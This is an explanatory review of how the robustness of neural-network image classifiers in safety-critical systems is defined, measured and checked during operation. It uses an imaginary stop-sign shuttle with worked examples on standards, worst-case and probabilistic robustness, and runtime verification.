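# Evaluating the robustness of neural-network classifiers in safety-critical systems during operation

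## What is being measured, and why is a test before release not enough?

A neural-network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as camera images, into a fixed set of classes. Its robustness is, roughly, how well it keeps giving correct answers when the inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or tampered with. Engineers mostly assess robustness before release, on collected images whose correct class they already know. Robustness is much harder to assess during operation, the period after release when the system receives real inputs and its outputs have consequences.

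Consider a small automated shuttle that carries passengers around a fixed route. A camera faces forward, and a classifier assigns each image to one of two classes, "stop sign" or "no stop sign". (The shuttle is imaginary, and so are all its figures.)

An image reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score *z* per class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

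score for class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the raw scores are 2.0 for "stop sign" and 0.5 for "no stop sign", the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the class scores are 0.82 and 0.18. The label is the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps over many labelled images so that the score of the correct class tends to rise.

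The shuttle is safety-critical because its failures can injure people. A missed sign can send it into a junction in front of a car, and a false alarm can throw standing passengers forward. Developers of such systems commonly prepare a safety assurance case, which is an auditable, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Test results are an obvious form of evidence to include.

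### Where evidence from before release runs out

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) worked on the assurance case for a driverless regional train. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, they attribute much of the difficulty to a gap between what developers intend a system to do and what they have specified. Training sets a network's weights, so no line of the program describes a stop sign, and nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do in every situation. The surroundings are also hard to specify, because an open railway line or a public street contains more combinations of weather, light, traffic and clutter than anyone can write down. Testing these combinations cautiously would require an impractically large number of samples.

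Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the shuttle misses fewer than one stop sign in a million approaches. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The test therefore needs about three million approaches without a miss. One shuttle making a hundred approaches a day would need about 82 years to complete them.

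Even three million clean approaches would be evidence of future performance only if future approaches resembled them. Ordinary training and testing assume that the training data, the test data and future inputs all come independently from the same distribution. According to *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), this assumption fails in most cases, because a finite data set can hardly represent everything a system will meet. The result, a model that does well in development and badly in deployment, is usually called train-serving skew. If the shuttle team collected all its images in one summer with one camera and then split them at random for training and testing, both sets would have the same gaps, and a high test score could not reveal them. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that jointly publish most technical standards on AI, acknowledged in their technical report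 24029-1 on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2021) that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance.

The tested network may also differ slightly from the one used on the road. Engineers often adapt a network to the hardware that will run it, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. ISO/IEC (2025) warned in its draft standard 24029-3 on statistical assessment that such changes can affect robustness, and recommended measuring their effect at deployment. The rounding could change a classification with a score of 0.501, but probably not one with a score of 0.82.

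### What changes once the shuttle is running

After release, the classifier's inputs change as hedges along the route grow across signs, paint fades, and the lens gets scratched. Each change is small, so the inputs drift away from the test set without anything visibly going wrong on any single day.

Designers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. The shuttle's might be its own route, in daylight, below 20 km/h, without snow. ISO/IEC's draft uses a close relative of this idea, the "domain of use", a region of possible inputs marked out by attributes such as weather, lighting and road conditions. The draft calls for a check during operation that the domain in actual use still matches the one the developers validated. It would have operators regularly collect representative data from service and apply the original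 thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher. (Whether the law obliges them to is a separate matter.)

That plan requires ground truth, which is not available on the road. In a test, every image comes with its correct class, so engineers can check the classifier's answer against it. If the shuttle carried a device that always identified stop signs correctly, it would not need the classifier. People can label recordings later, but by then the shuttle has crossed the junction, and their labels can be wrong. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that this value need not match reality. If an annotator mistakes a faded stop sign for an advertisement, "advertisement" becomes the ground truth under that definition, but safety depends on what the sign actually is.

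Without the correct class for each live image, nobody can compute the live error rate directly. Engineers can still alter a live image slightly, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. This measures stability, which ISO/IEC defined in the same draft as unchanged output under specified perturbations of the input. For a classifier, a perturbation is a change that should not affect the correct class. Stability is easy to check, but it doesn't show that the outputs are correct, since a classifier that answers "no stop sign" to every image is perfectly stable.

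Time is also short. At 18 km/h the shuttle covers five metres a second. If a sign becomes legible at 30 metres and braking takes 10 metres, any check on the label has to finish within four seconds, while new images keep arriving. Engineers on a test track can repeat an approach with a cleaner lens and see whether the label changes, but a particular combination of low sun, wet road and parked van occurs only once on the route, and afterwards the team has only the recording.

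### Three sources of disturbance

Accidental corruption is unintended damage to an input. For example, a raindrop on the shuttle's lens turns the sign into a red blur. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists blur, brightness changes and signal transmission distortion among the typical cases for images.

In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the disturbance to cause an error. For example, a vandal with some technical knowledge places stickers on the sign so that the classifier outputs "no stop sign" while a human driver would still stop. The altered image is an adversarial example, a perturbed input that changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong. Early attacks altered pixels too slightly for people to notice. As Ben Braiek and Khomh describe, attackers have since moved on to visible changes in the physical world.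 These changes require no access to the shuttle's computer.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier receives in operation and those used to train and test it. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of collecting traffic-sign images where it rarely snows and then encountering the same signs in heavy snow. The shuttle encounters this shift when its operator moves it to a mountain town for the winter.

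A shift can be just a change in how often familiar kinds of input appear. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recognition system validated on equal numbers of male and female speakers, which can perform differently when 80% of its users are men. Suppose the stop-sign classifier is right on 99.5% of images in good light and 95% at dusk. Its overall accuracy is 99.05% on a test set with nine bright images for every dim one, but 97.25% in December, when half the images are taken at dusk. The error rate nearly triples, from 0.95% to 2.75%, although the classifier's accuracy on each kind of image is unchanged.

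The three sources overlap. Snow on a sign looks like corruption in one image, but it becomes a dataset shift when it appears in images all winter. Classifications also differ. Wang and colleagues report that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 treats dataset shift as part of robustness to corruption. ISO/IEC's draft includes adversarial examples among the disturbances that can occur inside the intended domain. The sources are still worth separating because they call for different evidence. Engineers can imitate raindrops by adding random blur to stored images, but this reveals little about an attacker, who searches for a pattern that fools the classifier. A change in the mix of bright and dim images can't be seen in any single image.

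### What the standards mean by robustness

The most common definition comes from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Wang and colleagues, using the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989, define robustness as the ability of an AI system to "maintain its level of performance under ...". The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) changed two terms in this definition. It replaced "ability" with "degree", which makes robustness something to measure, and "performance" with "functional correctness", meaning the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, the second change was made because "performance" usually means speed to software engineers.

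No camera classifier can meet the standard of "any circumstances" taken literally, because if mud covers the whole lens, the image contains no trace of the sign. ISO/IEC 25059 lists some circumstances, including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs and external interference. An older ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, quoted in the systems engineering reference SEBoK under *Robustness (glossary)*, is narrower and requires correct function despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Neither quantifies these conditions. Someone assessing the shuttle would still have to decide how heavy the rain may be, on which roads, how many missed signs are tolerable, and whether the right response to thick fog is a correct label or an alarm.

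Ben Braiek and Khomh propose a definition that includes most of these. Under it, a deployed model is robust if input variations within a stated domain of potential changes do not reduce its predictive performance below a permitted level. How much loss is tolerable depends on the application, and they expect it to be far less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3 repeats the "any circumstances" wording but requires the assessing organisation to document the intended domain, the atypical conditions under study and, where the method needs it, the expected behaviour. Schnitzer and colleagues, writing about railways, likewise conclude that measuring a system's overall robustness is generally impractical, while measuring its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions is feasible. A usable claim for the shuttle would therefore be something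 like "on this route, in daylight, with rain up to 5 mm an hour, the classifier misses at most one in 200 images that contain a stop sign".

That claim sets a minimum level of performance. One method in the ISO/IEC draft instead judges robustness by how much performance drops between normal and disturbed conditions. On that measure alone, a classifier that goes from 70% accuracy in dry weather to 69% in rain rates as more robust than one that goes from 99% to 95%, even though the second is far more accurate in both conditions.

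ISO/IEC documents also conflict on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness one component of reliability, and ISO/IEC (2023) repeated that placement in the companion standard 24029-2 on formal methods. Wang and colleagues found that the technical report 24028 and the draft of 22989 instead treat reliability as part of robustness. Standard 25059 is not fully consistent itself, since it lists reliability among the environmental conditions under which a robust system must stay correct. The European draft of its second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), on which voting closed in March 2026, changes neither the definition nor the placement.

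The relationship between robustness and reliability affects what a test in heavy rain can support. If robustness is part of reliability, the test supports one piece of a larger reliability claim. If robustness includes reliability, calling the shuttle robust also means claiming that it runs properly on a dry, sunny morning, which the rain test alone cannot support. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relationship is still not fully understood. Until the standards bodies settle it, a buyer does better to ask which failures the supplier counted, and under which conditions, than to rely on either word.

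### One input, one model, one system

The definitions do not specify what must be robust. Wang and colleagues divide the literature into system-level and model-level work, and the model metrics into local and global ones, which gives three things to measure. Input-level, or local, robustness is how well the prediction at one given input withstands specified changes. Those changes must be formally defined. Model-level, or global, robustness summarises this over a set or distribution of inputs, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in service (the operational profile). System-level robustness is the ability of the complete shuttle, including its sensors, monitors and fallbacks, to keep performing safely under disturbance.

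A single prediction can be wrong even though the model is accurate overall and the shuttle stays safe. Suppose the shuttle approaches a junction one evening with the sun low behind the stop sign. The classifier outputs "no stop sign" with a score of 0.55, although it would have labelled a slightly darker version of the same image correctly. The prediction is therefore both wrong and fragile. The model still labels 99% of thousands of test images correctly, including images with glare, and one more error barely changes that average. The shuttle's stored map shows a stop line at this junction. A monitoring component detects the conflict between the map and the label and applies the brakes, and the passengers notice only a slightly abrupt stop.

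Whether that stop counts in favour of robustness depends on the document. Under ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3, a system can achieve robustness through organisational means, such as detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator. CEN's draft lists "fail safe" under safety, which is separate from the reliability group that contains robustness.

The system can also fail when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose it labels every image correctly, but a fault in the data link delivers each image two seconds late. At five metres a second, the shuttle starts braking ten metres too late and rolls through the junction. Schnitzer and colleagues caution that the effect of a component's metrics on the safety of the whole system may not be immediately clear, and that fixed thresholds for those metrics can create false confidence. They want safety engineers, AI specialists and people who know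 the application to judge the metrics together.

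## When is a classifier robust at a single input?

Robustness at a single input depends on which changes to that input one has in mind. In their survey, Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". The network is locally robust there if it also answers "car" for every version rotated by up to five degrees. Most research uses a set of changes that is easier to handle mathematically. If *x* is the list of numbers that makes up the input, and δ is a list of changes to add to it, the set contains every δ up to a chosen size γ:

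*B* = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ γ}

The double bars mean the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. The L2 size is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|. For images with brightness values scaled from 0 to 1, researchers often set an L∞ limit of 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

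A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, and a person would barely notice. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same L2 size, 1.73, but an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the limit. An L2 limit of 1.75 therefore admits both changes, while an L∞ limit of 8/255 admits only the faint one. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry, stress that the analyst picks the measure of size and that nature does not supply it. (How to pick it well is a later subject.)

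### Four questions about the same set

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts the research on local robustness by the question it asks about this set. A classifier small enough to solve by hand shows how far the answers can differ. It takes two numbers, computes the score

*s*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5

and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero and "no stop sign" otherwise. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the label is "stop sign".

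The simplest question is whether any change in the set alters the label. Writing *f*(*x*) for the label at *x*, the classifier passes if

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ in *B*

and a single exception makes it fail. In the example, a change δ moves the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. The most damaging direction under L2 is straight towards the boundary, (−0.6, −0.8), and each unit of distance in that direction costs 5 points of score. With γ = 0.9 the score can fall no lower than 0.5, and the classifier passes. With γ = 1.2 the score falls to −1 at the point (1.28, 0.04), and it fails.

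Instead of fixing γ in advance, one can ask how far it can grow before a label change becomes possible. The answer is the robustness radius:

*r*(*x*) = inf {‖δ‖ : *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*)}

The "inf" is the smallest size of change at which the label can change. For a linear classifier, the radius is the score divided by the most that a change of size 1 can lower it. Under L2, the radius is 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1. Under L∞, both coordinates can fall by a full unit at once, which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius is 5/7, or about 0.71. A radius is therefore meaningless unless the distance measure is stated with it.

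The exact radius is hard to compute for a large network, so engineers usually estimate lower and upper bounds. A proof that no change up to some size alters the label gives a lower bound, and the distance to any label-changing input that an attack finds gives an upper bound. A change larger than the upper bound does not necessarily alter the label, although Wang and colleagues state that it always does. For instance, moving the example point from (2, 1) to (5, 5) is a change of L2 size 5, but it raises the score to 30 and leaves the label the same.

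Attack software usually works with the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, because the loss varies smoothly where the label jumps. The corresponding question is how high the loss can be driven:

max over δ in *B* of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)

where *y* is the correct class. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax score for the correct class. If "stop sign" has raw score *s* and "no stop sign" has raw score 0, this works out as log(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss at (2, 1) is about 0.007. Its maximum is 0.47 when γ = 0.9 and 1.31 when γ = 1.2. With two classes, the label turns wrong when the loss reaches log 2, about 0.69, so the maximum also shows how narrowly the input passed or how badly it failed.

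The label test, the radius and the maximum loss all depend on the single most damaging change. Probabilistic robustness depends on all the changes, weighted by how likely they are. The assessor chooses a probability distribution ω over the set, draws δ from it at random, and asks how often the label survives:

PR(*x*) = P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*)), with δ drawn from ω

The share of random changes that alter the label is 1 − PR(*x*). Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 disturbs each coordinate of the example point independently. The score then varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5. The label flips only if the score drops by at least 5, or two standard deviations, which happens with probability 2.3%. The other 97.7% of noisy copies keep their label, although the point fails the worst-case test at an L2 radius of 1.2.

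Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and about 5.6% of these copies land more than 1.2 from the input, outside the set used in the worst-case test. If the assessor discards those copies, the share of flips falls to about 1%. If the noise is instead spread evenly over the disc of radius 1.2, the share rises to about 4%. The classifier, input and radius are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed distribution.

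A share of flips also gives no idea how bad the bad cases are. Zhao lists several tail measures that do. The ρ-essential supremum is the level of loss that only a share ρ of random changes exceeds. Conditional value at risk, borrowed from finance, is the average loss over the worst share ρ, and entropic value at risk is a more cautious upper bound on that average. Conditional value at risk has a convenient formula:

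CVaR = min over *t* of { *t* + (1/ρ) · E[max(*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) − *t*, 0)] }

E is the average over the random changes, and the best *t* is the loss at which the worst share begins. In the example, with ρ = 5% and minus the score as the loss, the worst 5% of the Gaussian copies have scores below 0.89. Their average score is −0.16, just on the wrong side of the boundary. Setting ρ = 1 gives the plain average. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the worst case, provided the noise can reach every part of the set.

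### A stable answer can be wrong

Of the four formulas, only the one for the loss uses the correct class, *y*. The other three compare the classifier's label for the altered input with its label for the original, so they measure stability. Replacing *f*(*x*) with *y* in these formulas would measure correctness under perturbation, for instance as P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*).

Suppose the point (2, 1) comes from an image with no stop sign. Its stability is unchanged, with an L2 radius of 1 and 97.7% of noisy copies keeping the label "stop sign". But the classifier is now right on only 2.3% of the copies, those in which the noise pushes the score below zero. With two classes, the probability that a noisy copy keeps the classifier's original label equals the probability that the copy is classified correctly if that label is right, and the two probabilities add up to one if it is wrong.

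The literature does not make this distinction consistently. Zhao compares the prediction for a perturbed input with the original prediction, while *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) counts a perturbed image as adversarial if its predicted label differs from the ground truth. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes probabilistic robustness as the chance that the prediction stays unchanged, but the accompanying formula uses the true class. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, has the same mismatch.

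Both teams avoid most of this problem by scoring probabilistic robustness only on images that the network originally classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is merely "robustly wrong" and deserves no credit. They also found that an earlier team's published code appeared to include misclassified images in its robustness score, and they corrected this in their own runs. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that if the original image is misclassified and a close neighbour is classified correctly, it is unclear which is the adversarial example. Their definition requires the original image to be classified correctly.

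That requirement can be met in a laboratory with labelled images. On the road, the shuttle's computer can calculate *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x* + δ) but has no *y*, so stability is the only one of the two properties that can be observed directly. ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3 similarly notes that test methods that compare outputs before and after a change do not need annotated data. Software can also run the loss search on a live image by using the predicted class in place of *y*. The result shows how easily the answer could be changed, whether or not it was right.

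The image the camera receives during operation may already be damaged. Suppose a vandal's stickers move the example input a distance of 3 in the most damaging direction, from (2, 1) to (0.2, −1.4). The score there is −10, the label is "no stop sign", and the L2 radius is 2. A stability check on this image would measure the wrong label as twice as robust as the right label on the clean sign.

### Worst case or probability?

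The argument for the worst-case view is that attackers choose the perturbation. An attacker who knows the example classifier's weights can calculate the direction (−0.6, −0.8) and move the input slightly more than one unit along it. This changes the classification every time, even though 97.7% of random changes fail.

This advantage grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has *d* inputs whose weights all have the same magnitude *w*, and each input can change by at most γ. An attacker who shifts every input by γ in the harmful direction moves the score by *dw*γ. Independent uniform noise within the same limits mostly cancels out, so its effect on the score has a standard deviation of only *w*γ√(*d*/3). The attacker's effect is therefore √(3*d*) times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. This ratio is about 2.4 with two inputs, but 96 with the 3,072 inputs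 of a small colour image, and random noise never comes close to 96 standard deviations in practice.

Experiments show a similar gap for neural networks, even though they are not linear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. With uniform noise and an L∞ limit of 8/255, the probabilistic score was 99.30%. When an attack searched for damaging changes within the same limit, the score was 6.33%.

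Zhao argues that a figure like 6.33% is often the wrong one to act on. In a benign environment, nobody is searching for the most damaging change, and natural disturbances such as raindrops don't depend on the network's weights. Safety engineers also rarely demand zero risk; they set a tolerable failure rate and require evidence that the system stays below it. They can use a probability as part of that evidence, but not the mere fact that an adversarial example exists.

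A worst-case score can also be too strict to distinguish between networks. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including ordinary training, training on randomly disturbed images, and adversarial training, which uses damaging examples generated by an attack. The two noise columns below give the average chance that an initially correct label stays the same under uniform noise of up to the stated size. The last column gives the share of all test images still classified correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

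| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Label survives noise up to 0.03 | Label survives noise up to 0.12 | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.02% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.18% |

Ordinary training and noise training are equally ineffective against the attack, but they differ by 23 percentage points under strong random noise. That difference would matter a great deal for a camera operating in the rain.

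Adversarial training has the best score in every robustness column, and Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise. One reason to doubt this is that the noise scores leave out images the network misclassified from the start, and the first column shows that the adversarially trained network misclassifies far more of them. Multiplying each network's accuracy by its survival rate at 0.03 gives the share of cases in which the label was right and stayed right, which is 83.5% for adversarial training, 92.6% for ordinary training and 93.3% for noise training. On a shuttle that mostly sees mild noise, the adversarially trained network would therefore be wrong most often, despite having the best robustness scores. At 0.12 adversarial training is first, with 79.5%, against 66.4% for noise training and 44.6% for ordinary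 training.

Defenders of the worst-case view reply that repetition makes a flip likely. The flip probability of 2.3% applies to one noisy copy, but over 100 independent copies the chance of at least one flip is about 90%. An attacker who can only try random noise will therefore succeed against the example classifier fairly soon, and ordinary noise will cause a flip fairly soon even without an attacker. The tolerable probability depends on how many images arrive and how much harm a single wrong label can do.

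They can also point out that probabilistic robustness depends on an assumed noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that every earlier study of probabilistic robustness takes this distribution as known, although in practice it rarely is, and that the usual Gaussian and uniform choices are only illustrations. A pass on the worst-case test does not depend on the distribution assumed. If no change in the set alters a correct label, the label stays correct with probability 1 under any distribution confined to that set, so the worst-case score can never exceed the probabilistic one.

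As a compromise, they propose taking the lowest probabilistic score over a family of plausible distributions. If the family includes distributions that put all their weight on one point, the result equals the worst-case score, because one of those points is the adversarial example. With a more limited family, the result lies between the worst-case score and the ordinary probabilistic score. They train a small auxiliary network to search for the most damaging mixture of Gaussian noises. In the CIFAR-10 test that gave 99.30% under uniform noise and 6.33% under attack, the search produced scores from 86.51% to 95.01%, depending on what information was available for generating the noise.

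Those scores are probably still too high. Noise that may adapt to each image can also be independent of the image, so its true minimum score cannot be higher than the minimum for image-independent noise. But the search found minimums of 95.01% for adaptive noise and 91.10% for image-independent noise. It must have missed worse distributions in the adaptive case, and it may have missed some in the other cases too.

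Mu and Lim object to the probabilistic definition. It usually includes a tolerance, such as "at most 1% of neighbours change the label", and somebody has to justify the 1%. No finite sample can establish with certainty that the true share is below the tolerance, so the practical claim also needs a confidence level, which makes it a probability about a probability. The objection is fair about readability, but engineers accept the same structure in any sampling test. If 300 randomly sampled neighbours all keep their label, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such neighbours would change it.

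The worst-case claim needs no tolerance, but confirming it is harder. Mu and Lim note that even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, so nobody can try them all. If an attack runs out of time without finding an adversarial example, one may still exist. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that new attacks had broken each published defence within a few weeks.

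## Can each live input be checked before its label is used?

Computing a robustness radius requires the network and an input, but not the correct class. In principle, the shuttle's computer could therefore check every camera image before the brakes respond to its label, and withhold the label if a small change to the image would change it. The main obstacle is time. At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and a check that takes longer than that has to skip frames or fall behind.

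If a check proves that no change up to size ε alters the live image's label, then tampering up to that size did not cause the label. Suppose a vandal produced the live image by altering a clean one by at most ε. The clean image is then within ε of the live one, so the proof covers it, and the classifier would have given both the same label. The guarantee does not hold for alterations larger than ε, and it does not help if the classifier would have mislabelled the clean image anyway.

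### Proving a radius for every image

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed rejecting live inputs with a small radius. An input's radius is the largest distance within which every nearby input gets the same label. Until then, engineers had used verifiers, programs that prove properties of networks, to grade a network on known images. In this study, the verifier checks whether the label is the same everywhere within a given distance of the live image. To find the radius, a program repeats this check, halving the range of possible radii each time. Narrowing a range of 0 to 0.256 to a width below 0.001 takes about nine checks.

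Exact answers are slow to compute. On a network of only 100 units that classifies handwritten digits, one answer took 11 seconds on average, so computing a full radius, which requires several answers, would take more than a minute and a half. The team therefore used an incomplete verifier, which is faster but sometimes returns "unknown" for an image that is robust.

An incomplete verifier passes a whole region of inputs through the network and computes a range that must contain every possible output. If both inputs to the two-number classifier from the previous section vary by up to 0.5 around (2, 1), the score lies between 1.5 and 8.5. It is always positive, so the label "stop sign" holds throughout the region. In deeper networks the computed ranges are too wide because the method loses information about how quantities depend on each other. For example, if *u* lies between 1 and 3, the simplest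 version puts *u* − *u* between −2 and 2, although the result is always 0. The proven radius is therefore a lower bound on the exact radius. On the 100-unit network, the non-zero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius, and answering each question took about a quarter of a second.

The table gives the average proven L∞ radius for three of the networks, with ten inputs in each category. The digit networks classify images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the photo network classifies images from CIFAR-10.

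| Input | 100-unit digit network (95.8% accurate) | Convolutional digit network (98.6%) | Convolutional photo network (73.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0227 | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Misclassified, unaltered | 0.0056 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM attack, step 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM attack, step 0.05 | 0.0066 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
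| HopSkipJump attack | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

On the digit networks, correctly classified images had about three to four times the radius of misclassified ones. The attacks differ because they stop at different distances from the class boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that works, so they end just across the boundary, where a tiny change would restore the old label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in a single step and can land well inside the wrong class.

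On the photographs, FGSM images were almost indistinguishable by radius from correctly classified ones. In two other versions of the photo network, images made with the larger FGSM step even had a larger average radius than correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. The typical radius for a photograph, 0.0017, is also less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, so a typical proof does not cover even the smallest change that the file could record.

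During operation, a single check of whether the radius exceeds a chosen threshold is enough, so the system doesn't have to compute the full radius. On the convolutional digit network, with 100 random inputs per category, a threshold of 0.010 rejected 80% of the misclassified images, at least 97% of the images from each attack, and 4% of the correctly classified images. A threshold of 0.016 rejected every image the network labelled wrongly, but also 28% of those it labelled correctly.

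Even a 4% false-alarm rate is high when errors are rare. Out of 10,000 unaltered digits, this network labels about 9,862 correctly and 138 incorrectly. The 0.010 threshold would reject about 394 of the correctly labelled images and 110 of the others, so nearly four in five rejections would be false alarms. The error rate would fall from 1.38% across all images to about 0.29% among those accepted. If the shuttle's frames behaved like these digits, the check would reject more than one correctly labelled frame every second.

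An attacker who knows about the check can also aim for a large radius. In the previous section's sticker example, the wrong label had twice the radius of the right one, so it would pass any threshold that the clean sign passes. The study acknowledges this risk and suggests a second test, which checks whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution, as those of correct inputs often do. But the radii failed a standard test of normality on 9 of the 34 networks, and the second test worked less well when clean and attacked images arrived in random order. None of the attacks in the experiments was designed to evade either test.

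Verifiers have improved since the first exact tools. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) describes how Reluplex pioneered one family of exact proofs, Marabou handled larger networks, and Beta-CROWN scaled further by propagating bounds through the layers. Graphics processors can calculate many such bounds at once, but Liu and colleagues did not use them. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual limit of verification at about 1,000 neurons. The best tools exceed that on some image networks, at least for small perturbations, but even a three-second proof takes about 90 times as long as the 33 milliseconds available for each frame.

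### Saving the exact proof for last

The shuttle must brake or call a human operator whenever an alarm is raised, and an incomplete verifier raises some alarms on robust inputs because its bounds are loose. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Păsăreanu, 2022) proposes a sequence of checks to avoid these false alarms without running an exact proof on every input.

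The cascade starts with an incomplete check that needs little computation. If this check proves the input robust, the system uses the label. Otherwise, an attack searches for a label-changing input within distance ε. If the search succeeds, the original input is certainly not robust, and the system raises an alarm. An exact verifier runs only if the incomplete check and the attack are both inconclusive.

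The two-number classifier illustrates all three steps. The quick check in this study uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the scores can change with the input. For the example classifier, the true limit is 5 points per unit of L2 distance, so the score of 5 at (2, 1) gives a radius of 1. If the software has only a loose limit of 10, it can prove a radius of only 0.5, and the quick check fails at ε = 0.9. The attack also fails, since the score cannot fall below 0.5 within that distance. The exact verifier then proves the label robust and prevents a needless alarm. At ε = 1.2, the attack would find the point (1.28, 0.04), where the label is different, so the exact verifier would not run.

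Mangal and Păsăreanu tested the cascade on two networks, one that classifies handwritten digits and one that predicts how alert a driver is, for use in cars that sometimes hand control back to a person. Both networks were small, with three or four hidden layers, and were trained in a way that encouraged robustness. The table gives the share of test inputs that each step settled.

| Test set and L2 limit | Cheap check proves robustness | Attack finds a label change | Exact verifier settles | Unresolved |
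|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver alertness, 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver alertness, 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

Some inputs stayed unresolved because the exact verifier, Marabou, handles only linear constraints and cannot represent an L2 ball. The experiment instead checked one box inside the ball and another around it. A label change in the inner box is also a label change in the ball, and a proof that the label stays the same throughout the outer box also covers the ball. The unresolved inputs had neither a label change in the inner box nor a proof for the outer one.

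The exact verifier ran rarely, as the design intended, but it hardly ever prevented an alarm. It found a label change for every digit on which it reached a result. It proved robustness for 0.02% of the 11,819 driver inputs, or about two, at the smaller limit and for none at the larger. In these tests, a system that raised an alarm whenever the Lipschitz check failed would have behaved almost identically. This may be because the networks were trained to pass the same kind of check. The verifier might prevent more alarms on a network trained differently.

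Most of the alarms would still be a nuisance, because an input can be fragile at distance ε and have the right label. The cascade would have raised an alarm on about 8% of the unattacked test digits at the smaller limit and 55% at the larger one.

The study does not report running times, and the cascade could be slow even though the exact step is rare. Suppose the quick check takes 1 millisecond, the attack 20 milliseconds and the exact proof 10 seconds. With the digit results at 0.3, the average per image is 1 + 0.0789 × 20 + 0.0077 × 10,000, or about 80 milliseconds, of which the exact proof takes 77. The shuttle also has to meet its deadline on every frame, not just on average. A practical version would need a time limit, with an alarm if a check exceeds it, and could run the exact proofs later in the depot on recorded images.

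### Sampling around the image

An approach that needs less computation is to run the classifier on many noisy copies of the live image and count how often the label flips. This estimates the flip probability from the previous section. The method works on a network of any size, without access to its weights.

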